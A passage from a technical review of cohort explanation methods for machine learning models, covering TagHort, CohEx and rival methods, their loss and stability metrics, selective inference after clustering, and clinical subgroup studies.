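TagHort makes the description part of the search. The user first selects some features as descriptors and turns them into yes-or-no tags. Each category becomes a tag, and a continuous feature such as age becomes several tags, one for each range. TagHort then computes a local explanation *w<sub>i</sub>* for every instance, once, and passes the tags and explanations to a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best solution that satisfies a set of conditions. The conditions are:

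- Every cohort has at least one member.
- Every instance belongs to exactly one cohort.
- A cohort has a tag if and only if all its members have that tag.

A further condition fixes the numbering of the cohorts, so that the solver does not treat renumbered copies of a solution as different.

The solver works in two steps. It first maximises descriptiveness, the number of tags on the cohort with the fewest. It then looks for the most compact cohorts among the solutions that keep this number, by minimising

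$$\text{compactness}=\sum_{t=1}^{k}\;\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ x_i,x_j\in C_t}}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2$$

where *C<sub>t</sub>* is cohort *t*. Despite its name, a lower value means tighter cohorts.

Suppose the tags in the potassium example are "low BMI", "high BMI", "low potassium" and "high potassium". With two cohorts, the highest possible descriptiveness is 1, and only the split by BMI and the split by potassium achieve it. With LIME's slopes, the BMI split has a compactness of 80 and the potassium split has a compactness of 13,510, so TagHort chooses the BMI split. With four cohorts, one for each combination of BMI and potassium, descriptiveness rises to 2 and compactness improves to 22. Four cohorts are better on both objectives, although the model has only two rules.

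The compactness formula also favours cohorts of similar size. For each cohort, the sum over pairs equals the number of members times the sum of their squared distances from the average, so if a cohort doubles in size and its spread stays the same, its contribution quadruples.

Putting descriptiveness first can lead to the wrong cohorts. Suppose the table also recorded sex and smoking, that all the women had never smoked and all the men had, and that both BMI groups and both potassium groups included men and women. A split by sex would give each cohort two tags, and the BMI split would give each only one. TagHort would have to split by sex even if the model ignored both sex and smoking. Meng and colleagues chose this order because they consider a solution with fewer tags undesirable. The descriptive clustering method they adapted repeats the two steps to map the whole trade-off, which would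 let a user see how much an extra tag worsens the clustering.

### Importance prediction error

To choose the number of cohorts, TagHort uses a form of held-out error called the importance prediction error. For each held-out instance *i*, let *Z<sub>i</sub>* be the set of cohorts whose tags it has in full. TagHort predicts the instance's explanation as the average of those cohorts' explanations and compares it with the actual explanation *w′<sub>i</sub>*:

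$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\Bigl\lVert w'_i-\frac{1}{|Z_i|}\sum_{t\in Z_i}\bar w_t\Bigr\rVert^2$$

Here *w̄<sub>t</sub>* is the explanation of cohort *t* and *l* is the number of held-out instances. For methods with disjoint cohorts, each instance matches exactly one cohort, so no averaging across cohorts is needed.

If a new patient matches two cohorts with slopes of +20 and −20, the prediction is 0, which is wrong for everyone. The formula penalises such overlaps, but it is undefined for an instance that matches no cohort. Anyone who uses it should report how many such instances there are and decide how to treat them. The global explanation is a reasonable prediction for them.

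### The inflammation study

Meng and colleagues tested TagHort on a model that predicts inflammation from diet and personal characteristics. The data came from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a large US health survey, and the measure of inflammation was the blood level of C-reactive protein. From 19,460 eligible adults, they kept the thirds with the lowest and highest levels, about 12,900 people. A boosted tree model told the two groups apart with 76.4% accuracy on test data, compared with about 50% for guessing. Including the middle third would have made the task harder.

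They computed SHAP scores for the 2,582 people in the test set. BMI had by far the most influence, so clustering all the scores would mostly have grouped people by BMI's effect. They therefore clustered only the scores of the 17 food features and made the tags from personal characteristics such as age, sex, smoking and hypertension.

Five-fold validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn, led to the choice of four cohorts. Compactness kept improving as the number of cohorts grew, but the importance prediction error stopped improving at four. Descriptiveness also levelled off there, at two tags.

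Meng and colleagues then compared TagHort with a version of REPID that splits the same kind of scores with a decision tree. REPID had a lower importance prediction error at every number of cohorts. They attribute this to REPID's disjoint cohorts, since TagHort sometimes has to average several explanations. But with four cohorts, REPID's were very unequal in size, and their descriptions relied on ethnicity and education, which had little or no importance to the model. REPID's error was lowest with 16 cohorts, where the tree also used age, BMI and hypertension, but more than half of those cohorts had fewer than 40 members.

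This comparison supports TagHort's claim to more balanced cohorts, but REPID was more accurate by the study's own measure. A minimum cohort size, like the one in GRANITE, might have fixed much of the imbalance. For the same model, using held-out error to choose the number of cohorts gave 4 with one method and 16 with the other, so held-out error does not reveal a "true" number.

### How far the nutritional findings go

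Two of the four cohorts contained only people who had smoked. In both, the SHAP scores for carrots, tomatoes, dried fruit and seeds were higher than average, meaning that these foods raised the predicted risk more or lowered it less. Meng and colleagues conclude that the model treats fruit and vegetables as less effective against inflammation in smokers, and they link this to smokers' greater need for vitamin C.

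The scores do not establish this, because a SHAP score depends on how much of the food a person eats as well as on the food's effect in the model. Suppose the model lowers everyone's score by 1 point for each 10 g of carrots, and smokers eat 10 g less than average. The average SHAP score for carrots among smokers is then +1, even though carrots have the same effect on everyone. Comparing the slopes of the SHAP scores against intake in each cohort would show whether the effect itself differs. The tag "ever smoked" also includes people who gave up years ago, whose need for vitamin C may differ.

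Non-alcoholic drinks, which include sodas, had higher scores in the smokers' cohorts, especially among people without hypertension. The studies cited in support are only indirectly relevant. One concerns the joint effect of drinks and smoking on a lung disease in Korean adults, and two concern sugary drinks and new cases of hypertension. Meng and colleagues also found that alcohol had its most inflammatory scores among women who had never smoked. They suggest that either hidden confounders or a bias in the model could explain this. These are all reasonable hypotheses for nutrition research, but the study does not show that any food affects inflammation differently in these groups.

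### Necessary and sufficient descriptions

Alcohol stood out in the cohort tagged "female" and "never smoked", but not all women who never smoked belong to that cohort. They cannot be in either of the smokers' cohorts, but some may be in the fourth.

This is why Meng and colleagues call the tags necessary rather than sufficient conditions for having an explanation like the cohort's. "Necessary" is slightly too strong, because the tags are necessary only for membership in the cohort. A man who smokes could have exactly the same food scores as the women in this cohort, but TagHort would have to put him elsewhere because he lacks the tags.

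The tags in the cohort's description don't justify concluding that the model treats alcohol as especially inflammatory for every woman who has never smoked, that it treats alcohol differently for all men, or that sex and smoking are the reason for the difference. A reader could easily draw the first conclusion and might also draw the others. Reporting what share of the people with both tags belong to the cohort would prevent the first mistake.

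In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) look for an input region *A* and a range of outputs *B* such that the model's output falls in *B* when, and only when, the input is in *A*. Their score multiplies the share of instances inside *A* with outputs in *B* by the share of instances outside *A* with outputs not in *B*. Ordinary rules leave the second share unknown because they do not cover inputs outside the region.

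The same calculation works for explanations. Take "positive potassium slope" as the property to describe:

| Description | Inside, with a positive slope | Outside, without one | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI of 35 or more | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| BMI of 20 or more | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| BMI of 25 or more | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The first description is sufficient but not necessary, and the second is the reverse. The product of the two shares is the same for both descriptions, so it is better to report the shares separately. Small samples can also mislead. Chen and colleagues show that even a wrong region can get a high score with only one instance from each side.

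### Writing rules for existing cohorts

Users who already have cohorts can describe them afterwards. According to *Interpretable Clustering* (2024), a survey, few methods write rules for clusters that already exist. Cluster-Explorer is one of them, and it works with any clustering algorithm. Its rules join conditions with "and", and Ofek and Somech judge each rule by three criteria:

- **Coverage** is the share of the cluster's members that satisfy the rule.
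- **Separation error** is the share of the instances satisfying the rule that belong to other clusters.
- **Conciseness** is 1 divided by the number of conditions.

In Ofek and Somech's example from census data, a cluster has 373 members. A rule with three conditions, on age, education and relationship status, matches 370 of them and 20 people from other clusters. Its coverage is 370/373 = 0.99, its separation error is 20/390 = 0.05, and its conciseness is 0.33.

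The user sets a threshold for each criterion. Cluster-Explorer divides each numerical feature into ranges in several ways, then searches for combinations of conditions that enough members share to meet the coverage threshold. It discards rules whose separation error is too high, and any rule that another one beats on at least one criterion without being worse on the rest. In the example, a rule with two conditions has a coverage of 0.95, a separation error of 0.04 and a conciseness of 0.5. (The paper's introduction gives its coverage as 92%.) This rule and the first rule each do better on at least one criterion, so the user sees both. Cluster-Explorer discards a third rule, with values of 0.88, 0.04 and 0.33, because the two-condition rule has the same separation error and better coverage and conciseness.

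Across 98 clusterings, Cluster-Explorer's average quality score was 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the next best method, which extracts rules from a random forest, and 0.58 for a simple decision tree. The quality score is the average of coverage, conciseness and 1 minus the separation error. Cluster-Explorer is designed to optimise these quantities, so its lead is unsurprising. The three methods ranked in the same order in the user study, which is more independent evidence.

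These criteria also measure the weakness of TagHort's descriptions. Their coverage is always 100%, because every member has all the tags, but their separation error can be high. If there were 1,000 women who had never smoked and 600 of them belonged to the cohort, the separation error would be 40%.

Some cohorts have no good rule of this kind. One example is the cohort of patients with at least five of nine risk factors, where the factors are independent and each is present in half of all patients. The best rule with one condition names a single factor, and has 64% coverage and 36% separation error. Adding conditions lowers the coverage further, so no rule meets the thresholds in Ofek and Somech's experiments, which were at least 80% coverage and at most 30% separation error. But "at least five of the nine" describes the cohort exactly, so a user should consider counts and totals before giving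 up on a description.

A description that combines "and" with "or" can cover a cohort made up of separate groups. *Disjunctive and Conjunctive Normal Form Explanations of Clusters Using Auxiliary Information* (2025) uses two non-overlapping lists of tags and requires every member to have at least one tag from each. In the potassium example, clustering SHAP scores put the four high-risk patients together, although two have a high BMI and a high potassium intake and the other two have low values of both. The four share no tag, so TagHort could not describe them. The description "(high BMI or low potassium) and (low BMI or high potassium)" fits all four and nobody else, but it is hard to read, which suggests that the cohort should be split in two.

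Rules written separately for each cohort may overlap or leave some instances without a rule. A decision tree avoids both problems. *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) fits such a tree to any existing clustering. The tree may move some instances to a different cohort, so its coverage and separation error still need checking, preferably on held-out data.

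## Testing the result: published scores and what they miss

Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with several other methods in three experiments, using the losses and stability scores they had defined. CohEx scored best on most measures, but some of its advantage comes from how the measures work.

### The three experiments

The first experiment used simulated patients with two features, their age *A* and the fraction *H* of their relatives who had a disease. Patients had an 80% chance of having the disease if

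$$4\left(\frac{A}{100}\right)^2+(0.75H)^2\ge 0.4$$

and a 20% chance otherwise. Everyone older than about 32 meets this condition whatever their family history. The target model was the decision tree with two levels of questions. Meng and colleagues chose LIME as the explainer because its samples can come from outside the cohort, which makes locality difficult to achieve.

The second experiment used data on hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012. The target model, built with the boosted-tree software XGBoost, accounted for 95% of the variation in rentals. The explanations came from SHAP.

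The third was the digit experiment, which used DeepLIFT explanations for 200 images of sevens and nines. The neural network was 94% accurate on test images. Meng and colleagues asked for four cohorts, two more than the number of digits, so that a method could find subgroups within each digit.

Every method produced four cohorts in all three experiments. CohEx's penalty for extra cohorts was therefore zero, and the losses below measure only generalizability.

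### The methods compared with CohEx

Two of the baselines were adaptations of VINE and REPID. The original methods group curves, but the adaptations used the same LIME, SHAP or DeepLIFT scores as CohEx. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the original methods would have performed. The adapted REPID also loses its main guarantee, because the proof that its loss contains only interactions applies to curves.

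Another baseline, which Meng and colleagues call hierarchical cohort explanation, computes the local explanations once and runs CohEx's clustering algorithm once. "One-pass version" is a clearer name, because it differs from CohEx only in not repeating these two steps.

The last baseline was GALE, which reweights feature importance and which Meng and colleagues combined with VINE and REPID. It comes from van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*. They wanted to summarise LIME explanations of text classifiers, where adding up the scores gives common words like "the" a high rank simply because they occur so often. GALE gives more weight to features whose importance is concentrated in one class. If *w<sub>xj</sub>* is the importance of feature *j* for instance *x*, and *S<sub>c</sub>* contains the instances that the model assigns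 to class *c*, the share of the feature's importance in that class is

$$p_{cj}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{x\in S_c}|w_{xj}|}}{\sum_{c'}\sqrt{\sum_{x\in S_{c'}}|w_{xj}|}}$$

The entropy of these shares, *H<sub>j</sub>* = −Σ<sub>c</sub> *p<sub>cj</sub>* log *p<sub>cj</sub>*, is low if one class has most of the importance and high if the classes have similar amounts. GALE multiplies the feature's importance by

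$$1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are taken over all features.

GALE always gives a weight of zero to the feature with the highest entropy. This hardly matters with thousands of words, but the simulated patients have only two features, so one of them always gets zero weight. Suppose age has a total importance of 64 among patients predicted to have the disease and 36 among the others, while family history has 81 and 1. The shares, which are computed from the square roots of these totals, are 0.57 and 0.43 for age, and 0.9 and 0.1 for family history. Age has the higher entropy, so GALE sets its importance to zero, even though its overall total is larger (100 against 82).

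### Published scores

These are the results for bicycle rentals with SHAP. The figures after ± show the spread between runs, and lower is better except for cohort stability:

| Method | Generalizability loss | Locality loss | Cohort stability | Importance stability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 3.60 ± 0.40 | 80% ± 18% | 3.08 ± 0.59 |
| REPID | 1.16 ± 0.00 | 2.53 ± 0.01 | 100% ± 0% | 2.11 ± 0.00 |
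| One-pass version | 0.48 ± 0.12 | 3.19 ± 0.02 | 39% ± 10% | 2.60 ± 0.01 |
| CohEx | 0.32 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 44% ± 14% | 0.10 ± 0.09 |

CohEx has the lowest value on all three losses, but its cohorts vary a lot from run to run. GALE is missing because it needs classes, and this model predicts a quantity.

The other generalizability losses are less favourable to CohEx. They include two further tests from the appendix, in which Meng and colleagues exchanged the explainers for the patients and the bicycles:

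| Method | Patients, LIME | Patients, SHAP | Bicycles, LIME | Digits, DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.0011 | 0.0000 | 0.074 | 1.55 |
| VINE with GALE | 0.0006 | – | – | 1.47 |
| REPID | 0.0012 | 0.0000 | 0.075 | 1.35 |
| REPID with GALE | 0.0005 | – | – | 1.33 |
| One-pass version | 0.0018 | 0.0350 | 0.090 | 1.94 |
| CohEx | 0.0006 ± 0.0003 | 0.0091 ± 0.0028 | 0.059 ± 0.047 | 1.31 ± 0.30 |

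Meng and colleagues write that CohEx performs best on this objective, but REPID with GALE has a slightly lower loss on the patient data with LIME. That lower loss means little, because GALE removes one of the two features and with it all of that feature's variation. On the digits, CohEx leads REPID with GALE by 0.02, much less than the spread of 0.30 between CohEx's own runs. Its lead on bicycles with LIME is also well within the spread. The digit results are weak for every method because all of them produced very unequal cohorts. VINE's were the most unequal, with very few images in three of the four.

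VINE and REPID clearly score best on the patient data with SHAP. The target model is a small decision tree, so a patient's SHAP scores depend only on which side of a few thresholds the patient's age and family history fall. This gives only a handful of different explanations, which four cohorts can separate almost perfectly. Meng and colleagues object that several of these cohorts had the same explanation. But recomputation can also produce uninformative explanations. If a cohort and all its mixed rows lie within one leaf of the tree, the model's prediction is constant there and every recomputed score is zero.

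CohEx had the lowest locality loss in all five tests. Its lead was large with SHAP and DeepLIFT, but with LIME on the bicycle data it scored 0.15 to VINE's 0.17, and each score had a spread of about 0.10.

### What the one-pass version isolates

The one-pass version uses the same clustering algorithm as CohEx, so comparing the two should show what the loop adds. On the bicycle data with SHAP, the loop reduced the generalizability loss by a third and the locality loss by 84%.

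Recomputation seems to add little to the instability of CohEx's cohorts. Meng and colleagues attribute the instability to both recomputation and the trial-and-error search in SRIDHCR, but the one-pass version, which recomputes nothing, had slightly lower cohort stability than CohEx in four of the five tests and equal stability in the other. The first thing to try would therefore be more random starts or a better search.

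CohEx may choose different cohorts from the one-pass version, and its explanations also use different reference data, so the comparison does not show whether the loop finds better cohorts. A third version could separate these effects by clustering once and then recomputing the explanations for the final cohorts. If its scores matched CohEx's, a single recomputation would be enough.

The same uncertainty affects another of the paper's findings. On the bicycle data, one feature dominated most of the baselines' cohort explanations, whereas CohEx gave more weight to the other features. Meng and colleagues consider this a sign of better locality, but it may also result from the choice of reference data. A feature that defines a cohort loses importance when the reference data come only from that cohort, which makes the remaining features look relatively more important.

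### Losses on different scales

The generalizability loss is an average squared distance between explanations, so it depends on the size of the scores. Methods that use different reference data produce scores of different sizes, so comparing their losses can favour the worse explanation.

The switching function shows this, in a calculation that does not come from the CohEx paper. Take the correct cohort with *x*<sub>6</sub> ≤ 0, where the model returns *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> instead of *x*<sub>3</sub> + *x*<sub>4</sub>. With the whole data set as reference, the signed SHAP scores are

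$$\phi_1=\tfrac34x_1,\quad \phi_2=\tfrac34x_2,\quad \phi_3=\tfrac14x_3,\quad \phi_4=\tfrac14x_4,\quad \phi_6=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)$$

Each score averages zero over the cohort, so the loss is the sum of their average squares. The average square of a feature that is uniform between −1 and 1 is ⅓, which gives

$$L_{\text{global}}=2\cdot\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot\tfrac13+2\cdot\tfrac1{16}\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac1{16}\cdot\tfrac43=0.50$$

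With reference data from the cohort alone, the scores are simply *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and zero for the other features. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{cohort}}=\tfrac13+\tfrac13=0.67$$

The second explanation is the faithful one, because the model ignores features 3 and 4 in this cohort. However, the first has the lower loss. By symmetry, the two numbers are the same for the other cohort.

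Recomputation can also make the loss too low. Suppose a model returns *x*<sub>1</sub>, so there is no reason to divide the data. With absolute SHAP scores and a single cohort, the loss is 0.083. If we split the data at *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and recompute, instances are closer to their cohort's average, so the scores shrink and the loss falls by three quarters, to 0.021. Without recomputation, the loss would have stayed at 0.083.

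Dividing the loss by the average squared size of the scores corrects for this:

$$L_{\text{normalised}}=\frac{\sum_j\sum_{x\in X_j}\lVert \omega(x\mid X_j)-e_j\rVert^2}{\sum_j\sum_{x\in X_j}\lVert \omega(x\mid X_j)\rVert^2}$$

For a method that does not recompute, the original explanations take the place of ω(x | X<sub>j</sub>). With absolute scores, the examples give:

| Model and explanation | Loss | Average squared size | Normalised loss |
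|---|---|---|---|
| Switching function, whole data set as reference | 0.133 | 0.500 | 0.27 |
| Switching function, cohort as reference | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| Single rule, one cohort | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| Single rule, two cohorts, recomputed | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.25 |

The faithful explanation of the switching function now scores better, and the useless split does not improve the score. Normalisation does not help with exact signed SHAP scores that use the cohort as reference. Their averages are always zero, so the normalised loss is always 1.

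The CohEx paper does not report the average size of each method's scores, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 0.48 to 0.32 on the bicycle data reflects better cohorts. Raw losses are fairer to compare when the methods use the same scores. For example, Amoukou and Brunel compared two ways of forming clusters for the switching function, using the same kind of importance scores for both. The average variance within clusters was 0.002 when they clustered the scores and 0.012 when they clustered the raw inputs. Clustering the scores also identified more of the active features.

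The importance stability loss has a related problem. If the scores are fixed, adding one instance to a cohort of *n* moves the cohort's average by only 1/(*n* + 1) of the instance's distance from it. VINE's loss on the bicycle data was 3.08. With 50 members in each of the four cohorts, the added instance would need an average squared distance of about 2,000 from the cohorts' explanations to produce that loss. VINE's average squared distance within cohorts was 0.66.

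Meng and colleagues let the baselines recompute their explanations after the instance was added. If the explanation before the addition still used the whole data set, most of the loss would come from the change in reference data. The SHAP results for patients also suggest this, because VINE and REPID both scored 0.6175 with no variation between runs, even though the added patient was random.

### Rerunning a method on the same data

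REPID's 100% score for cohort stability on the bicycle data means less than it seems, because every run gives the same cohorts. Neither its tree nor SHAP scores computed exactly for a boosted-tree model involve random choices.

With LIME, whose samples are random, REPID's stability fell to 47% on the patient data and 2% on the bicycle data. No method scored higher than 2% there, and both CohEx and the one-pass version scored exactly zero with no spread. The adjusted Rand index is zero whenever one grouping puts every instance together and the other does not, so these scores are a reason to check whether one cohort contains nearly all the data.

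A user usually wants to know whether another sample from the same population would lead to similar cohorts. Suppose splitting patients by BMI or by waist measurement reduces a tree's loss by almost the same amount. A tree refit to the same data set might split on BMI every time and score 100%, while trees fit to new samples might split on each feature half the time. If the two splits each divide the patients into equal halves and agree on 75% of them, the adjusted index between them is about 0.25. The average over pairs of samples would be about 0.63.

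To measure this, a user can draw many random halves of the data, form cohorts on each, and assign the same held-out instances to every version of the cohorts. The user can then compare these assignments with the adjusted index. This works for CohEx and trees because both assign new instances by feature values. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) instead adds a little randomness to a deterministic clustering algorithm and measures how much the number of clusters varies between runs.

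### What the locality test compares

The locality loss puts methods that keep their original explanations at a disadvantage, whatever cohorts they produce, because those explanations depend on the whole data set.

Suppose two trees split the switching function at *x*<sub>6</sub> = 0, but only one recomputes its SHAP scores. The test replaces the model's outputs outside the cohort with random ones. For the tree that keeps its original scores, the average absolute scores of features 3 and 4 fall from 0.125 to 0, and that of feature 6 falls from 0.233 to 0.167, if there are enough reference rows for the random outputs to average out. The locality loss over both cohorts is 0.07. For the tree that recomputes, the loss is 0 because SHAP's mixed rows never leave the region. The two trees have identical cohorts, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of reference data.

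A loss of zero does not prove that an explanation is free of outside influence, either. With signed averages, both trees would have a loss of zero, because positive and negative values cancel on both sides of the switch.

CohEx's low locality losses are therefore good evidence for recomputing explanations, but they do not show that supervised clustering is better than a tree. Testing that would require a tree that also recomputes its explanations, such as GADGET, which Meng and colleagues cite as related work but did not test. On the bicycle data, such a tree might improve on CohEx's 0.50, since its box-shaped regions would keep the mixed rows inside the cohort.

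### Masking tests

Unlike these scores, a masking test checks an explanation against the model's predictions. Amoukou and Brunel used one on R-LOCO, and van der Linden and colleagues had earlier used one on GALE. If *x*<sup>(k)</sup> is a document without its *k* highest-ranked words, and *f* is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, the score is

$$\text{AOPC}_K=\frac{1}{K+1}\Bigl\langle\sum_{k=0}^{K}f\bigl(x^{(0)}\bigr)-f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr\rangle$$

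where the angle brackets stand for the average over all documents. AOPC is short for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher score means that the ranking found more influential words.

The tests of GALE used two models, one that judged whether sentences from reviews were positive or negative and one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Removing words in the order of LIME's own global ranking worked only slightly better than removing them at random. GALE's weighting clearly improved on LIME's ranking in both tasks. A plain average over the documents containing each word did slightly better than GALE's weighting on the reviews, which had only two classes, but worse on the newsgroups. GALE is therefore an odd choice for the simulated patients, who have two classes and two features.

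The same test can show whether cohorts help. The user removes features from held-out instances in the order given by their cohort's explanation, then repeats the test with the global ranking. In the switching function, features 1 to 4 have equal global importance, so their order in a global ranking is random. Replacing two of the four with their average value of zero changes the squared prediction error by 0.33 on average. Replacing the two active features, which a cohort explanation ranks first, changes the error by 0.67. If the cohort ranking did no better than the global one on a real model, the extra cohorts would not be helping.

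The result can depend on how the test replaces the missing values. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) tests an explanation method for models of genetic data by measuring the deletion area, which is lower if the model's output falls quickly as important variants are removed. It runs the test in two ways. One keeps the altered genotypes close to those observed in real data, an assumption the explanation method also makes. The other changes each genetic variant independently, which favours methods that score variants separately.

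In the first test, the new method scored 0.35 and integrated gradients, an established alternative, scored 0.47. In the second, they scored 0.39 and 0.48, but a version of SHAP with observed genotypes as reference data also scored 0.39. The paper treats the second test as the main comparison because the first has the new method's assumption built in. The same caution applies to testing cohort explanations, because replacing features with values from the same cohort favours explanations that use the cohort as reference data, and replacing them with values from the whole data set favours global ones.

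### Comparing cohorts on the data that formed them

An ordinary significance test of whether a feature matters more in one cohort than in another is misleading if it uses the same data that produced the cohorts, because the algorithm chose them to have different explanations. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls this reuse of the data "double dipping".

Suppose 100 patients all have a true potassium slope of 20, and LIME adds noise with a variance of 3. Clustering the estimated slopes into two groups roughly separates the highest 50 from the lowest 50, so the groups average about 21.4 and 18.6. In an ordinary test that uses the known variance, this difference is eight standard errors, even though the model treats all the patients alike.

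Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrated the problem with simulated data in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They drew 100 points from a single normal distribution, divided them into three clusters, and compared the averages of two of the clusters. Across 2,000 such data sets, the ordinary test found significant differences far too often.

Splitting the data into one part for clustering and another for testing did not solve the problem, because each test point was assigned to the cluster of its nearest neighbours using the same values that were then compared. In the potassium example, assigning new patients by their noisy slopes would again put the high slopes in one group and the low ones in the other.

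Cohort explanations can avoid this problem in a way that ordinary clustering cannot, because we can assign instances to cohorts by their feature values and then compare their explanations. A user can form the cohorts on one part of the data, fix the rule that assigns instances by their features, and apply it to held-out instances. Noise in a held-out patient's slope then does not affect that patient's cohort. The explainer should use reference data from the first part, so that the held-out explanations do not depend on each other. CohEx, trees and R-LOCO all have suitable assignment rules, but methods that assign new instances by their explanations do not.

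If the noise comes from the explainer, the user can also run LIME twice with different random samples, form the cohorts using the first set of slopes, and compare the cohorts using the second. In the example, the slopes in both cohorts would average about 20 in the second run. This checks only for LIME's noise, so it does not show whether the cohorts would still differ in a new sample of patients.

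*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the statistical methods for this problem and divides them into three families.

**Selective inference** keeps all the data and adjusts the test for how the clusters formed. Gao and colleagues' test considers only data sets that would have produced the same two clusters. In one of their illustrations, the clusters' averages are 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have found the same clusters at any distance above 2.8. Suppose that, without any clustering, the probability would be 0.03% for a distance of at least 4 and 2% for a distance of at least 2.8. The ordinary p-value would be 0.0003, and the selective p-value would be 0.0003/0.02 = 0.015.

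Later versions cover k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) tests one feature at a time, which is closer to what a user of feature importance wants to know. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) extends the approach to procedures with several steps. Each test is valid only for particular algorithms and under particular assumptions about the data, often including that values are normally distributed. None of these tests applies directly to CohEx, because it changes the explanations during its search.

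Splitting the information in the values gives the clustering and the test separate data. If the values have normal noise with a known variance, a user can draw extra noise of the same variance, then add it to the values to make one copy and subtract it to make another. The two copies are independent, so one copy can form the clusters and the other can test them.

*Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation* (2026) compares this splitting approach with a selective test. Both gave false positives in 4.6% of simulations, close to the intended 5%. When the true difference was moderate, splitting detected it 73% of the time and the selective test 45%. But with splitting, the test applies to the clusters found in the noisier copy, which may differ from the ones the user reports.

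A synthetic comparison runs the whole procedure on artificial data without real groups and checks whether the result on the real data is stronger. For cohort explanations, the equivalent would be to run it on a substitute model with no interactions, fitted to the target model's predictions. The substitute's features have the same effect everywhere, so any improvement from dividing the data into cohorts comes from the procedure. The check is reliable only if the substitute otherwise matches the target model closely.

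A valid test can find a real difference in average scores between cohorts even when the model follows the same rule in both. For example, if a model returns *x*<sub>1</sub>, a split at zero gives average SHAP scores of 0.5 and −0.5 with the whole data set as reference. Comparing slopes avoids mistaking this difference for a change in the rule. Running many tests also produces false positives. Four cohorts form six pairs, so testing ten features in each pair takes 60 tests, and about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Bi and colleagues add that a division into groups does not prove that distinct types exist, since people on either side of a boundary may be very similar.

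### A practical checklist

1. **Start with a known answer.** Run the whole procedure on an artificial model with about as many features and instances as the real data. Amoukou and Brunel's tests suggest also varying the number of cohorts. On the switching function, k-means with anything from 2 to 20 clusters found 96% to 98% of the active features, so extra clusters did little harm.
2. **Hold out some instances** before forming any cohorts, and use them to measure how well the cohort explanations predict local ones.
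3. **Normalise the loss.** Report it next to the normalised loss for a single cohort and for random cohorts of the same sizes. For exact signed SHAP scores, switch to absolute scores or slopes first.
4. **Resample the data** when measuring cohort stability, and list the cohort sizes.
5. **Recompute for every method.** Before concluding that one way of forming cohorts is better, give all of them the same explainer and the same rule for choosing reference data.
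6. **Mask features in two ways,** with replacement values from the cohort and from the whole data set. A ranking that wins only one of these tests may owe its success to the replacement values.
7. **Compare cohorts on fresh data.** Use held-out instances, decide in advance which features to compare, and adjust for the number of tests. If there are too few instances to hold any out, present the differences as hypotheses.

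## Using cohort explanations to find subgroups and model faults

Researchers have used group explanations to look for types of patient, predict which part of an engine will fail and catch image classifiers that rely on irrelevant details. Most clustered explanation vectors, and none used CohEx. Their checks ranged from comparing results with known risk groups to editing an image and rerunning the model.

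### Patients at risk for different reasons

Lundberg and colleagues trained a boosted tree model to predict deaths among 14,407 people examined in a US health survey between 1971 and 1974. Hierarchical clustering of the SHAP scores sorted people mainly by age. The age bands contained smaller groups, including people with early high blood pressure, young people with signs of inflammation and underweight older people.

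Doctors already knew that these groups were at high risk, and clustering the raw features did not reveal them. The match with what doctors knew is reassuring, but it is a weak test because hierarchical clustering produces many small groups and the familiar ones are the easiest to notice.

The same researchers also explained a model that predicted whether patients with chronic kidney disease would have kidney failure within four years. The data covered 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients. They plotted the SHAP vectors along the two directions of greatest variation instead of clustering them. One direction followed creatinine in the blood, which shows how well the kidneys filter, and the other followed protein in the urine, a sign of kidney damage. Each measure identified some high-risk patients that the other missed, which supports the existing practice of using both. Predicted risk changed smoothly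 across the plot, so any division of these patients into types would be somewhat arbitrary.

Sakuragi, Uchino and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning-based individual analysis of acute kidney injury*, used a stronger check. They studied 616 cancer patients taking immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, of whom 112 developed a sudden kidney injury. They trained a model to predict such injuries up to seven days ahead and clustered the 112 patients by their SHAP scores just before the injury. Three kidney specialists read the medical records independently of the model and identified the main cause of each patient's injury.

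| Cluster | Patients | Most common cause | Patients with that cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Hypovolemia (too little fluid in the blood vessels) | 9 |
| 2 | 13 | Drugs | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | Drugs | 10 |
| 4 | 39 | Cancer cachexia (severe wasting) | 14 |

Sakuragi and colleagues conclude that the clusters reflect different causes, but no cause was significantly more common in some clusters than in others. Guessing each patient's cause from their cluster would be right for 39 of the 112 patients, compared with 30 if the guess were "drugs" for everyone.

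Survival over the next 90 days differed significantly between the clusters and was worst in cluster 4. The model had no information about survival, so this is independent evidence that the clusters are meaningful. However, 92% of the patients in cluster 4 developed their kidney injury in hospital, compared with 10% to 46% in the other clusters. The clusters may therefore separate patients more by how ill they were than by what caused the injury.

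### Subtypes hidden from the classifier

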